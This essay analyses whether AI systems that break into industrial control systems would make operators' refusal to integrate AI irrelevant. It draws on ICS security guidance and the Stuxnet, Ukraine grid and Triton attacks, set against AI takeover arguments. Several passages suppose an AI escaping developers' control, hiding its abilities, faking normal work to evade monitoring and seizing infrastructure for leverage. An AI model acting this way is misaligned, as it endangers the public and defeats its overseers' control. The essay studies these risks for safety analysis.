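# Whether AI-automated attacks on industrial control systems would make sanctioned integration irrelevant

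## Industrial control systems and the two ways an AI could come to command them

An industrial control system is the set of controllers, sensors, actuators and operator screens that run a plant or a network, such as a refinery, a water works or a power grid. These systems are part of operational technology (OT), the computers and networks that monitor and run physical processes, as opposed to the information technology (IT) of an office. When OT fails, a tank can overflow, a machine can wreck itself, and people nearby can get hurt, whereas an office system failure usually means lost data or time.

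An artificial intelligence could come to command an industrial control system in two ways. An operator could let it read from or act on the controls, which is sanctioned integration. Or it could gain access without the operator's permission, at a human attacker's direction or on its own initiative, which is the intrusion route. Some people hope to limit AI's power over infrastructure by limiting the control that operators grant. Those limits would be less effective if a capable AI could break in, and how much less depends on practical details of the pumps, networks and passwords involved.

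### One loop in a water plant

A town might get its treated water from a tank that a pump refills. A sensor measures the water level and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors, runs a control program and commands equipment many times a second. The program compares the reading with a set value, such as four metres. If the level is lower, the PLC starts the pump. The water rises, and the PLC stops the pump once the sensor readings show that the level is high enough.

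*PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a test of AI agents on real controllers, describes this cycle as a repeated scan in which the controller reads inputs, computes, sends commands, and starts again with inputs that the plant has since changed. Engineers call this a closed loop because the output affects the input. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), from the US standards institute NIST, contrasts it with an open loop, in which established settings fix the output, and with manual mode, in which people control the system entirely.

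The loop runs without anyone watching, and people typically access it through two machines. The operator screen shows the water level, the state of the pump and any alarms, and lets an operator change the set value, for example from four metres to five, or control the pump manually. Engineers use the engineering workstation to write the control program and load it into the PLC, so they can change how the PLC responds to the set value. A utility with dozens of tanks also has a control centre. Its server collects readings from each site every few seconds or every minute and can send out new set values, but the PLC at each site still runs its own loop.

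A safety instrumented system has its own sensors, logic and switches or valves, and its only purpose is to force the plant into a safe state when set limits are crossed. On the tank, a second sensor near the brim would cut power to the pump whatever the PLC was commanding. Not every water plant has such a system. Stouffer and colleagues describe them as typically used in chemical, refinery and nuclear processes, and a small water works may rely on something simpler. Designers used to keep the safety system physically separate from the ordinary controls, but some modern products let the two communicate or combine them in one device. Assante and Lee (2015), in *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain*, a paper for the SANS training institute, warned that putting the safety and control systems on one network greatly reduces the work an attacker has to do.

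### Why the control network is separate, and why it is still connected

Engineers usually draw a plant's networks as a stack of levels called the Purdue model. Nine security agencies from seven countries used this model in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), published by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The level sensor and the pump are at level 0, the PLC at level 1 and the operator screen at level 2. Level 3 holds site-wide systems such as the historian, a database of past readings. Levels 4 and 5 hold the office systems.

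Early control systems had little need for a guarded border between the levels, because they ran on specialised hardware, used proprietary protocols and connected to nothing outside. Cheap standard networking then replaced much of that equipment, and managers had good reasons to connect control systems to office networks. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and its foreign partners, lists real-time analytics, predictive maintenance and remote monitoring among the benefits. Billing platforms also need data from the plant, and vendors want to service their equipment without sending someone to the site.

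Operators try to keep the plant both connected and protected by putting firewalls and a buffer network, called a demilitarised zone, between it and the office. The plant copies its historian into the buffer, and office staff query the copy. A vendor who needs access connects to an intermediary machine there, which relays the session to the plant. Where the stakes justify the expense, an operator can install a data diode, hardware that physically allows data to pass in only one direction. The NCSC presents this sort of design as a goal, though, not a minimum requirement.

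In practice, the separation between office and plant networks is often incomplete. *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), which CISA wrote with four other federal bodies, describes bridged air gaps, misconfigured virtual networks, and access rules too permissive to isolate anything. If office and plant share login credentials, an intruder who steals them in the office can use them in the plant. Forrester analyst Paddy Harrington said the vast majority of sites have not had a true air gap for a long time, though this was his impression and he offered no count (TechTarget, *OT attacks shift from recon to physical control, raising stakes*). The age of OT equipment adds to the problem, because it commonly stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, and operators may have to plan an outage days or weeks ahead to install a security fix.

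Assante and Lee nevertheless argue that control networks are easier to defend than office networks, provided the operator has built them well. An intruder has to get through several layers, and defenders have another chance to notice at each one. They add that connecting the controls directly to the internet removes much of this advantage. The two views seem to describe different plants. A carefully layered refinery and a village pumping station with a remote-access box on the internet are both "industrial control systems", and general claims about how hard such systems are to enter tend to obscure the difference between them.

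### Why controllers accept commands from strangers

Many industrial protocols do not verify who sent a message. Their designers prioritized reliability and uptime, and assumed that every device on the network belonged to the plant. A PLC will therefore often accept a well-formed command, such as one to start a pump, from any machine that can reach it. An intruder on the network can also impersonate a device or alter a message in transit, so that the operator's screen shows a normal level while the tank empties.

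Secure versions of these protocols have existed for over two decades, as CISA acknowledged in a statement quoted in February 2026 by MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet. The agency had interviewed operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy and food to learn why so few use them. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the answers. Upgrading a component can cost as much as the component did. Some operators confused signing a message, which proves its origin, with encrypting it, which hides its contents, and worried that they would no longer be able to monitor their own traffic. Others feared delay, since one power-industry standard allows certain protective messages only 3 milliseconds from end to end. Digital certificates also expire, so a system could drop a safety message because nobody had renewed a certificate.

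These are sensible worries, but they mean that most of the protection comes from the border of the network. An operator grants or refuses an AI control through accounts, firewall rules and contracts. Where the protocol checks nothing, the PLC has no record of that decision, so a command from an authorised AI looks identical to the same command from an intruder.

### Five stages of an attack

We can divide an attack on a plant into five stages. The first is the foothold, initial access to a machine inside the target's network, often an office computer. The second is the crossing from there into the control network. The third is OT reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds the industrial systems and works out what they do. The fourth is command of a controller, so that it accepts the attacker's instructions. The fifth is physical effect, a change in the plant itself.

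Others divide the sequence differently. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation that catalogues attackers' methods, sorts attacks on industrial systems under twelve headings, from initial access to impact. Assante and Lee use two stages. The first resembles ordinary espionage and ends with access to the control system. In the second, the attackers develop an attack for that plant, test it on similar equipment and then deliver it. Months may pass between the two stages, and defenders are unlikely to see the development work because it happens elsewhere.

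The stages need not come in strict order. An attacker can skip the first two if a controller is connected directly to the internet. An attacker may also find a plant's plans without having entered the plant, either on a supplier's network or on the plant's own office network, where Assante and Lee note that much engineering information tends to accumulate. During reconnaissance, even scanning for devices can knock old equipment offline, an unintended physical effect that probably also reveals the intruder.

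An attacker who reaches the fourth stage may still fail to reach the fifth. Zhou and colleagues point out that a controller may accept a value that has no bearing on the process, that its own program promptly overwrites, or that changes the process too little or too briefly to do harm. In the water plant, an intruder might change a number that the PLC recalculates on its next scan, and the pump would keep running as before. If the intruder did begin to overfill the tank, the safety system might stop the pump. Overcoming such obstacles takes process knowledge, which means knowing how a particular plant behaves, which values matter and how its protections respond. The attackers behind Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, had this knowledge. Completed attacks remain uncommon. Waterfall Security Solutions, which sells industrial security, counted 57 cyberattacks with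 physical impact worldwide in 2025, according to TechTarget.

### Degrees of sanctioned integration

Operators can integrate an AI into their control systems to different degrees, and four levels cover most of the range.

At the lowest degree, the AI reads data. It might monitor the vibration of the water plant's pump to predict when a bearing will fail. In their guidance on AI, CISA and its partners recommend sending such data out of the control network, so that the AI never has a standing connection into it. Reading is the safest degree but still carries risk. The agencies rank network diagrams, equipment lists and logic diagrams among the data most valuable to an adversary, and an AI that has studied them has a fair amount of the process knowledge that an intruder would otherwise have to collect.

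At the next degree, the AI recommends an action, such as running the pump at night, and an operator decides whether to take it. The agencies suggest putting these recommendations through the plant's existing procedure for approving changes. They also warn that staff may come to rely on the advice and lose the skill of running the plant by hand. An operator who approves every recommendation without checking it gives the AI more control than it formally has.

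The third degree lets the AI change set values within limits. It could move the tank's target level between three and five metres to take advantage of cheap electricity, while the PLC kept the tank at that level. If the PLC's program or the safety system enforces the limits, they hold even if the AI misbehaves, but they may not hold if they are written only into the AI's own instructions.

The fourth degree is closed-loop control, in which the AI's output drives the pump directly or rewrites the control program without anyone approving each step. The agencies warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them, and that an AI may be too slow for processes with strict timing. In voluntary guidance, they advise operators to limit active control without a human in the loop, and say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

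Some PLCs already run small predictive models for tasks such as balancing loads or spotting anomalies. When the agencies described practice in December 2025, language models and the agents built on them mostly worked at the office levels, on data exported from the plant. The general-purpose systems that people worry about had therefore usually been given little authority over physical equipment, so there was little to withhold. That could change without much deliberation, because vendors increasingly build AI into the devices they sell, and some of those devices need an internet connection to work.

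An AI on the intrusion route starts with none of these permissions and has to find the data that an integrated AI is given. Only technical barriers limit what it can do, since no agreement confines it to advising or to a band between three and five metres. Integration can also make intrusion easier, because a persistent link that an operator opens for a helpful AI gives that AI, or anyone who compromises it, another path into the plant. Refusing integration keeps that path closed, though it doesn't close the others.

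### Three kinds of infrastructure leverage

Infrastructure leverage is the ability to disrupt, damage or keep control of infrastructure in a way that gives power over others. It comes in at least three kinds, some much harder to achieve than others.

Brief disruption is the easiest effect to achieve. The pump stops for an afternoon, staff drive out and run it by hand, and the town may never notice. Assante and Lee judge that denying service is significantly easier than manipulating a process to produce a planned result. Lasting equipment damage usually requires the harder kind of attack, because the intruder has to push a machine past its limits despite protections designed to prevent that. Such damage is useful to the attacker because restoring from backups can't repair a broken pump.

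Sustained control that can be used as a threat requires the ability to stop a water supply, restore it, and credibly stop it again the next week. Assante and Lee put the option of attacking again among the harder things to achieve. It is hard because a threat must be announced to be of any use, and an operator who has heard it can disconnect the plant, run it manually and search for the intruder. Hidden access held in reserve is valuable, but it gives an attacker this kind of leverage only if the attacker can keep it after revealing it.

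The boundaries in the list are not entirely firm. Stouffer and colleagues describe how the loss of one communications network could take a large generator offline and set off cascading blackouts that affect pipelines and water treatment, so a brief disruption in the right place can become a long one. An attacker able to hit hundreds of plants at once might also gain, through many small disruptions, some of the power that control of one plant could never give. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI makes attacks on that scale easy.

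### Two readings of "irrelevant"

The claim that automated attacks would make sanctioned integration irrelevant can mean two things. On the strong reading, withholding integration changes nothing, because an AI could do by breaking in anything it could have done with granted control. This requires the AI to get through all five stages at the plants that matter and gain leverage of the same kind and duration as an operator's permission would have given it. The strong reading is false if permission would give the AI even one important power that intrusion could not.

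On the weak reading, withholding integration changes little because a hostile AI would usually find it easier to break in. Someone can hold this view and still accept that granted control has advantages and that some plants are very hard to enter. The view could be right about a small utility with controllers on the internet but wrong about a nuclear plant, or right about brief disruption but wrong about sustained control. It could also become less accurate over time. If operators begin routinely giving AI systems closed-loop control, permission could become the easier route, and withholding it would then change a good deal.

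## The case that intrusion makes deployment choices irrelevant

The claim that break-ins would make an operator's permission irrelevant grew out of an older argument about AI takeover. Writers on takeover proposed hacking as one of the main ways an AI confined to a computer could escape, gather resources and become hard to shut down. They rarely discussed pumps or turbines. Applying their argument to industrial plants takes extra steps, and most of the disagreement is about those steps.

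### Hacking in the literature on AI takeover

The philosopher Nick Bostrom listed hacking among six "superpowers" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He counted an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeded the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, an AI could use hacking to steal hardware, money and infrastructure, and to escape human control. Bostrom also described sanctioned use. In the passage reproduced in *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, people come to use AIs to operate trains, industrial robots and military vehicles, mostly successfully but with occasional mishaps.

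In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), an essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that AIs no cleverer than people would still be dangerous because there could be so many of them. He assumed that training the first human-level AI would take about 10^30 computing operations and that running it would take 10^14 per second. The computation used for training would then be enough to run the AI for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, so the training hardware could run several hundred million copies for about a year each. Those inputs are guesses about a machine that Karnofsky supposed might arrive around 2036, but the argument requires only that the copies be numerous and skilled. They might, for example, infiltrate computers worldwide until they "can disable or control most others' equipment".

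Karnofsky expected people to deploy AI throughout the economy, but wrote that this "isn't strictly necessary for the situation to be risky". In an appendix, he considers a world where human-level AI is restricted to a tiny share of computers. He argues that a single AI could still hack into enough servers to make a few copies of itself, recruit some human allies, earn money and rent more servers. He thought this world might be more dangerous in many ways, since the first AI to get free would have little competition for computing power.

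In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers won't isolate their AIs and that isolation wouldn't work if they did. Developers make money by giving AIs access to the outside world, they say, and already connect them to the internet and let them run code. They say isolation would fail because any channel through which an AI does something useful is also a channel for harm. If the AI may talk only to one person, Alice, and she builds what it designs, it can still act on the world through her.

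The point about Alice doesn't apply well to a water works. A utility that declines to use AI has no Alice, so a hostile AI would have to break in, and Yudkowsky and Soares offer much less support for that. They mention humanity's "terrible track record of cybersecurity", and they summarise a neighbouring answer by saying that being on an internet-connected computer "isn't much of a limitation". Their own takeover story doesn't depend on industrial plants. According to The Argument's review *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, the AI in that story explores many avenues to power and then releases an engineered virus. If so, integration is irrelevant because the AI can win without touching a power station, which is a different claim from saying that it could seize the power station anyway.

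Later writers focused on infrastructure. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, Zvi expects AI to automate attacks on all systems soon, which would expose old and vulnerable ones that are often tied to critical infrastructure. In *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), Dubber and Lazar warn about fully autonomous agents that plan and carry out cyber operations for a military and then escape its control.

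### The argument in four premises

Nobody in this literature sets out the claim about industrial plants step by step. A fair reconstruction would be:

1. Access: a capable AI can reach many control networks without permission.
2. Knowledge: it can learn, inside the plant or from documents, whatever it lacks about the devices and the process.
3. Equal leverage: the infrastructure leverage it gains this way equals what an operator's grant would have given it.
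4. No hindrance: withholding integration does not materially hinder any of the above.

The last premise, no-hindrance, is needed even if an AI can take everything without permission, because doing so may still require more time and resources and be more likely to fail. Suppose an AI would gain control of a plant nine times in ten with the operator's permission and six times in ten by breaking in. It can take control either way, but refusing permission reduces the risk by a third. The no-hindrance premise amounts to the claim that this gap is close to zero, which the other three premises do not guarantee.

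### Access: skill, numbers and old equipment

The access premise is the best supported. An intruder usually starts in the office network, on computers much like those in any other business, so skill at attacking ordinary software carries over to a refinery or a waterworks with little adjustment. Karnofsky's impression was that security holes are widespread and that reasonably competent people can find many of them. AI has improved at this since he wrote, and Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) put one Anthropic model about seven months ahead of the trend on tests that mostly involve exploiting software flaws.

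Old equipment that operators can seldom patch is easier to attack. If AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use, a plant that patches once a year stays exposed for nearly as long as before while the number of capable attackers grows. The US grid is also expanding to supply AI data centres, and *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026) quotes Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior US energy official, on the "growing surface of attack" this creates. McDonnell adds that the US had so far avoided a large-scale breach of its grid.

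The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, argues in *The Problem* that a superintelligence could attempt many takeover approaches at once, and that "only one of them needs to work". This favours an attacker that can keep trying after failures. If each attempt on a plant has a 1% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, an AI that tries 300 plants has about a 95% chance of getting into at least one.

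It would get into only three on average, and those might be village pumping stations. Some kinds of leverage need many particular targets at once. *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, examines an attack that does $100 billion of damage. GovAI estimates that the attacker would have to cut off power to some 100 million people for about a week, roughly ten thousand times the disruption of the worst grid cyberattack so far. It considered both physical damage to critical equipment and a cascading blackout that the attacker sustains, and found no single narrow technical bottleneck in either. Attackers seem to be limited by their capacity to coordinate diverse skills against dozens to hundreds of targets.

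That finding counts against the idea that one lucky break-in is enough. But the millions of AI copies Karnofsky describes would be very good at coordinating many operations, so an AI might relieve the shortage that GovAI identifies. The assumption of independence is also doubtful because plants share suppliers and equipment. One flaw could give attackers access to many plants, and one detected failure could put all of them on guard.

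### Knowledge: documents, cheap study and patience

Specialised equipment once gave plants some protection, because few attackers would spend months learning a device they might never see again. Alspach (2026), in *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats*, collected testimony that this protection is weakening. Victor Wieczorek of GuidePoint Security described systems of which perhaps 12 exist worldwide. He said an attacker can now justify work that is useful against only one target, because it takes "$3 and three minutes with an LLM". Harry Thomas of Frenos said attackers can get from AI what they might previously have had to learn from an engineer who knew the system.

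Most of the people Alspach spoke to sell security products or consulting, and they gave impressions rather than measurements. Their examples are also mainly about devices. An attacker can know what a controller is and how it communicates without knowing how a particular boiler behaves when a valve sticks, and the three-dollar figure is not evidence about the boiler's behavior.

Defenders of the knowledge premise have two replies. One is that the missing knowledge is usually written down. Once an intruder has copied the engineering files from an office network or a supplier, an AI could read thousands of pages of drawings and manuals much faster than an engineer could. Doc McConnell of Finite State, who used to work at CISA, told Alspach that AI can help attackers assemble documentation, though he thought its main effect was to increase the volume and pace of ordinary attacks.

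The other reply is that an intruder could wait and learn. MIRI expects a superintelligence to hide its abilities until it can strike decisively, and Karnofsky compares the AIs he describes to a population that avoids doomed revolts and waits for a real chance. Neither was writing about industrial plants, but the idea applies to them. An intruder that can read a plant's sensor history can see how it starts up, shuts down and recovers from faults, and so learn things that no document records. This would be slow, since some faults happen only once in several years, and the longer the intruder stays, the more time defenders have to notice it. An AI that has compromised many sites could perhaps pool what it learns, at least where the sites are alike.

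### Equal leverage: the premise with the least support

The best argument that an intruder would have as much leverage as an authorized AI is that many controllers don't check who sent a command. Such a controller would fill a water tank in the same way whether the command came from an intruder or from an AI the operator had authorized.

Keeping control is harder, and the literature describes two ways an AI might do it, concealment and copying. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), an essay on how AI might disempower humanity, points out that Stuxnet gave false information to technicians at the Iranian plant it was damaging, and describes a hypothetical AI that does this to every system people use to monitor the world. Dubber and Lazar stress that a software agent can replicate and embed itself redundantly across networks, so removing one copy may achieve little. But staff can disconnect a plant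 and run it by hand, so an agent that is hard to remove from a network doesn't necessarily control the plant. Dubber and Lazar recommend investing in analogue backups, which would make little sense if they thought disconnection was hopeless.

The plot of *Stuxnet, not Skynet* also undercuts the premise. The AI hacks its way into rival AI companies, but it gets almost all of its physical power by persuading people to build and deploy factories and robots, which they do because the machines are profitable. One commenter replied that the story "concedes the entire argument that we should regulate uses", since an AI could never finish the takeover if people kept real control of dangerous equipment. Believers in the intrusion route would have to argue that the AI could also hack that equipment, which is possible but not shown in the essay.

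### No hindrance: what refusal takes away

The argument is that sanctioned integration is only one of many ways an AI could get into a utility's control systems. Refusing to integrate AI does little if the others stay open, because an AI that breaks in doesn't need permission.

In his appendix, Karnofsky seems to go further, arguing that limiting how many AIs people run could make matters worse by leaving plenty of spare computing power for one that escapes. A utility that keeps AI out of its control room creates no such surplus. His argument therefore only partly supports the no-hindrance premise. It shows that an AI could become dangerous without wide deployment, but not that any particular deployment adds no danger.

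MIRI doesn't accept the premise in full either, although it regards extinction as the default outcome if anyone builds superintelligence. It writes that people could still keep critical infrastructure from depending on AI, but that the window for this is plausibly closing. It worries that shutting AI down will do more damage as the economy comes to rely on it. MIRI writes that a hostile AI would make itself "indispensable or undetectable" until it could win. Breaking into systems might let it go undetected, but it can become indispensable only if people choose to rely on it.

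### What the two readings need

The strong reading, that withholding integration changes nothing, needs a demanding version of all four premises. The premise about "many control networks" has to cover every plant that matters. The AI has to know enough to do anything it could have done with permission, including delicate manipulations. Most importantly, intrusion has to give the AI the same kind of leverage as granted authority, for just as long. If granted authority has even one lasting advantage, the strong reading is false, even if every control network is easy to enter. Some safety researchers treat granted access as decisive for this reason.

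The weak reading, that withholding changes little, does not require equal leverage. It requires that a hostile AI could access a good share of plants, would know enough to cause the harm in question, and would usually find it easier to break in than to win an operator's trust, which is a comparative version of no hindrance. The knowledge needed depends on the harm, since stopping a process takes less than steering one. GovAI considers grid attacks that do $10 billion of damage qualitatively easier than those that do $100 billion. Someone could reasonably accept the weak reading for blackouts on the smaller scale but reject it for an AI that holds a region's electricity hostage for a year.

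### An AI with its own goals and a person with an AI

The premises about access and knowledge concern an AI's skill, so their truth depends little on whether the AI breaks in for its own ends or because a person tells it to. But the two cases have quite different implications for deployment choices.

An AI that acts on its own goals might be the same model that operators are considering for their control rooms, or a copy of it. The irrelevance argument is that such an AI could get around an operator's refusal to integrate it. To do so, it must also pursue an aim that its developer didn't intend, avoid the developer's monitoring and find somewhere to run. Karnofsky suggests that it might exploit holes in the developer's own servers and fake the appearance of normal work. The operator's refusal is therefore only one of several restraints that have to fail, and the developer's security is another.

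Suppose a criminal group chooses an AI model and uses it to attack a water utility. Whether the utility lets a different AI adjust its pumps has little effect on what the attackers' model can do, and a utility that uses no AI is still a target. Keeping AI out of the controls is nearly irrelevant in this case, but only because it was never much of a defence against outsiders. The main exception is that the criminals might hijack an AI that the utility has connected to its controls.

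For this kind of misuse, the more important deployment choice is the developer's decision about who may use a model, under what safeguards, and whether anyone can download it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) warns that the spread of capable AI hackers would lower the barriers for rogue actors. US officials seem to have had a similar concern. In July 2026 S&P Global reported that the Trump administration had contacted the utility industry when Anthropic, OpenAI and others appeared close to releasing models that could help defenders but also posed a threat in the wrong hands.

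When a person uses an AI to enter a plant's network, the incident supports the access premise. But it is weak evidence about whether an AI would do this unprompted, because the person chose the target and decided to go ahead. Human and AI attackers also have different motives. GovAI thinks the most capable states may already be able to mount a $100 billion attack on the US grid, and that fear of retaliation or escalation restrains them outside active conflict. An AI with its own goals has no cities to lose to retaliation, but it does have servers that could be attacked.

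Dubber and Lazar's military agents fall between the two cases. A state builds an agent to break into networks, gives it the tools, and then loses control of it. People authorised the intrusion but not what the agent does afterwards, and no utility's decision about integration was involved. Dubber and Lazar propose keeping such agents away from rogue actors, researching ways to degrade one that escapes, and building infrastructure that can run without computers. The last would reduce an AI's leverage whether it had broken in or an operator had given it the controls.

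## The case that knowledge of the plant still limits attackers

People who doubt that an AI could seize infrastructure by breaking in can accept that it would get into many control networks. They dispute that it would know enough about the plants to control them, and therefore that breaking in would give it as much leverage as sanctioned integration. They argue that intruders get into industrial companies all the time, but very few go on to produce a physical effect they had chosen in advance, because a break-in doesn't tell them how the plant works.

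Besides process knowledge, an attacker needs protocol knowledge to send a command that a controller will accept, and hardware knowledge to predict how the controller will respond. In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, Langner (2013) similarly divides an attack into spreading malware through ordinary computers, manipulating the controllers, and exploiting a weakness in the machinery to cause damage.

Physical attacks can be crude or engineered. In a crude attack, the intruder stops equipment, wipes a controller or changes values with little idea of the result, and accepts whatever harm follows. In an engineered attack, the intruder wants a particular effect and has to get past the protections and people that would normally prevent it. The argument that knowledge of the plant limits attackers is mostly about engineered attacks, and the best evidence for it is how much trouble the most capable attackers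 have had with them.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet targeted Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, where thousands of centrifuges spun uranium gas at high speed. Langner, an industrial security consultant, studied the code and television footage of the plant and found two attack routines. Most accounts describe the later one, which changed the speed of the centrifuge rotors. The earlier one was about ten times as complex and raised the gas pressure inside the machines. It hid this from the control room by replaying 21 seconds of recorded sensor readings in a loop.

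The makers of the pressure attack needed knowledge that no controller manual contains. Iran's centrifuges were an obsolete design that kept breaking, and its engineers had improvised a protection system that isolated failing machines and vented excess pressure so that the rest could keep running. The attack turned that system against the centrifuges. Langner suggested that whoever supplied the intelligence may have known the plant in minute detail.

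Knowing the plant's design wasn't enough for Stuxnet's makers, who also had to test the attack. Langner concludes that they must have used a working mock-up of the centrifuges filled with real uranium hexafluoride, because empty machines would have responded quite differently. *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer's study of why covert cyber operations disappoint the states that launch them, cites forensic evidence that Stuxnet took five years to develop.

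Even then, by Langner's analysis, a small oversight or a change at the plant could have left the pressure attack with no effect, or crashed a controller and exposed the operation. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages in each group, which would have disabled the attack. In 2009 the attackers switched to the simpler speed attack, in a version of the malware that spread more aggressively, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it the next year. The attackers had no way to call off the campaign, and they lost contact with the malware in August 2010 when Iran's telecoms provider blocked its connections.

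It is still unclear how much Stuxnet achieved. Langner estimates that it set Iran's programme back two years, but he concedes that the problems inspectors reported in 2009 could have had another cause. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* points out that Iran had built the plant so that broken centrifuges could be replaced quickly, as up to 10% could fail in a normal year, and that output of enriched uranium rose significantly in the winter of 2009–10. Langner thinks the attackers wanted slow attrition that looked like bad luck, so the lack of dramatic damage may not mean they failed. But even with years to prepare and superb intelligence, a state achieved at best a delay and never controlled the plant as an operator does.

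### Ukraine's power grid and Triton

Maschmeyer also reconstructs two attacks on Ukraine's power grid by Sandworm, a hacking group that investigators attribute to Russian military intelligence. He draws on his interviews in Ukraine, a joint analysis by SANS and E-ISAC, the American power industry's information-sharing centre, and reports by Dragos, an industrial security company.

In May 2014 Sandworm sent phishing emails to staff at Ukrainian power companies, and someone opened the attachment. By October the group was exploiting a flaw in the software operators use to monitor and control their equipment. Maschmeyer writes that the attackers then needed another fourteen months to learn to operate the systems they had reached. On 23 December 2015 they disconnected about thirty substations by hand, using the control system's ordinary functions, and cut power to some 230,000 people. They also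 flooded the companies' phone lines and wiped computers to slow the recovery. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours. The outage amounted to about 0.015% of Ukraine's daily electricity consumption.

Maschmeyer credits Sandworm's success mainly to luck, because the companies had discovered the intrusion months earlier and done nothing about it. That weakens the case a little, since an attacker doesn't need much skill at hiding if the victims ignore what they find.

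The second attack was more ambitious but achieved less. Sandworm had written malware that, in Dragos's assessment, could in theory have hit several sites at once and caused a few days of outages. It was also meant to disable devices that protect grid equipment from damage. Just before midnight on 17 December 2016, it shut down one substation near Kyiv. The grid operator, which had learned from the previous year's attack, switched to manual control and restored power in 75 minutes. The attempt to disable the protective devices failed. Joe Slowik of Dragos, whose analysis Maschmeyer cites, found that the attackers had misunderstood how the target equipment wrote network addresses, so it could not interpret their commands.

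Maschmeyer puts the preparation at 19 months for the first attack and 31 for the second. The second figure includes the first, so the new work took about a year. The failure also differed in kind from the one at Natanz. The attackers seem to have understood substations fairly well by then, but they failed because of a detail of the protocol.

Triton, malware discovered in 2017 at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, targeted the plant's safety instrumented system. Its makers had to learn how a specialised safety controller works, one that few outsiders ever handle. They evidently hadn't learned enough, because the safety system shut the plant down and the owner's investigation then exposed them. Zhou and colleagues list Triton among the cases showing that an attack on protective functions can affect physical operations. In this case the effect was a safe shutdown, which the attackers probably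 didn't want.

### The subversive trilemma

Maschmeyer explains results like these in general terms by classing hacking as a form of subversion, which means secretly exploiting flaws in a system of rules and then using that system against its owner. A spy who takes a job in a ministry does the same. Subversion is cheaper and less risky than war, but it depends on staying hidden inside a system that other people designed and can change.

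Maschmeyer describes a trilemma that limits an operation's speed, intensity and control, in which a gain in one tends to reduce the others. Speed is how soon after its start the operation takes effect. Intensity combines the severity of the harm to each target with the number of targets. Control covers both the attacker's hold on the system and their ability to cause only the intended effect. An attacker who hurries has less time for reconnaissance and makes more mistakes. Attacking more systems, or more sensitive ones, raises the risk of discovery. Careful control takes time and usually means leaving some targets alone. Maschmeyer argues that pushing hard on two of the three hurts the third doubly.

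He tests this on five Russian operations against Ukraine between 2014 and 2017. An attempt to sabotage the 2014 presidential election took only two or three months to prepare, and it failed because the attackers overlooked the election commission's backups. The grid attacks were slow and intense, and defenders reversed both within hours. NotPetya, a data-destroying program from 2017, took six months and spread by itself through ordinary computers. It measurably harmed Ukraine's economy, but its makers lost control of it and it caused much unintended damage.

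Five operations in one conflict, four of them by a single group, are a small sample, but Maschmeyer chose the conflict because the trilemma should have been least visible there. Russia was a leading cyber power, its spies had already penetrated Ukrainian institutions, and many Ukrainian plants ran on Russian technology. The repeated failures are stronger evidence for the trilemma because Russia had these advantages. His measure of speed is harder to accept because it counts elapsed time, and Sandworm may have spent part of those fourteen months waiting for a good moment.

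NotPetya also counts against using the trilemma to argue that process knowledge is what matters. It was the only one of the five operations with a measurable strategic effect, and its makers needed no knowledge of any industrial process. It damaged office computers indiscriminately, and that did more for Russia than two carefully prepared attacks on substations.

Healey (2022) objected in the online journal Lawfare that the verdict of limited usefulness ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied there that operations which rely on secret exploitation face the trilemma in any strategic context, and become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. If he is right, an AI trying to seize power in a hurry would be in about the worst position to use such operations. His reply also shows that much of the theory depends on secrecy, which some attackers can do without.

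### Which of these limits an AI could remove

Maschmeyer was writing about human hackers, who are slowed partly by a shortage of people with the skills to read the documentation, work out how an unfamiliar device behaves, and write code for it. Many copies of an AI could take over much of that work. Some of the slowness is organisational. An article in War on the Rocks attributes the pace of US Cyber Command's operations, which can take weeks or months, to an organisation built around patience rather than to technical requirements.

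An AI might also make fewer mistakes. A Ukrainian security expert told Maschmeyer that the Sandworm hackers were "just people" who had "screwed it up at some point". A second reviewer, whether a person or an AI, might well have caught the addressing error of 2016.

Other limits come from the target, and extra labour does much less to overcome them. One is the need to test the attack. The makers of Stuxnet had to find out how rotors full of uranium gas would respond, and they could not have learned this with any confidence from reading. An AI could build a simulation, but its accuracy would depend on data that, for an unusual plant, may exist only at the plant. Attackers could test on the real equipment, but this risks alerting the staff and can go no faster than the physical process. The plant may also change in the meantime, as Natanz did.

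The risk of discovery grows with the number of plants an attacker targets. Suppose an attacker wants to prepare 50 plants and strike them together, and each plant independently has a 5% chance of noticing the intruder before the strike. The chance that none of them notices is about 8%. Trying many plants helps an AI that needs only one success, but it makes surprise at every plant less likely. Better concealment would lower the 5%, and the Ukrainian utilities show that a plant that notices an intruder may not respond. Still, the risk depends on the defenders as well as on the attacker's skill, and defenders can use AI too.

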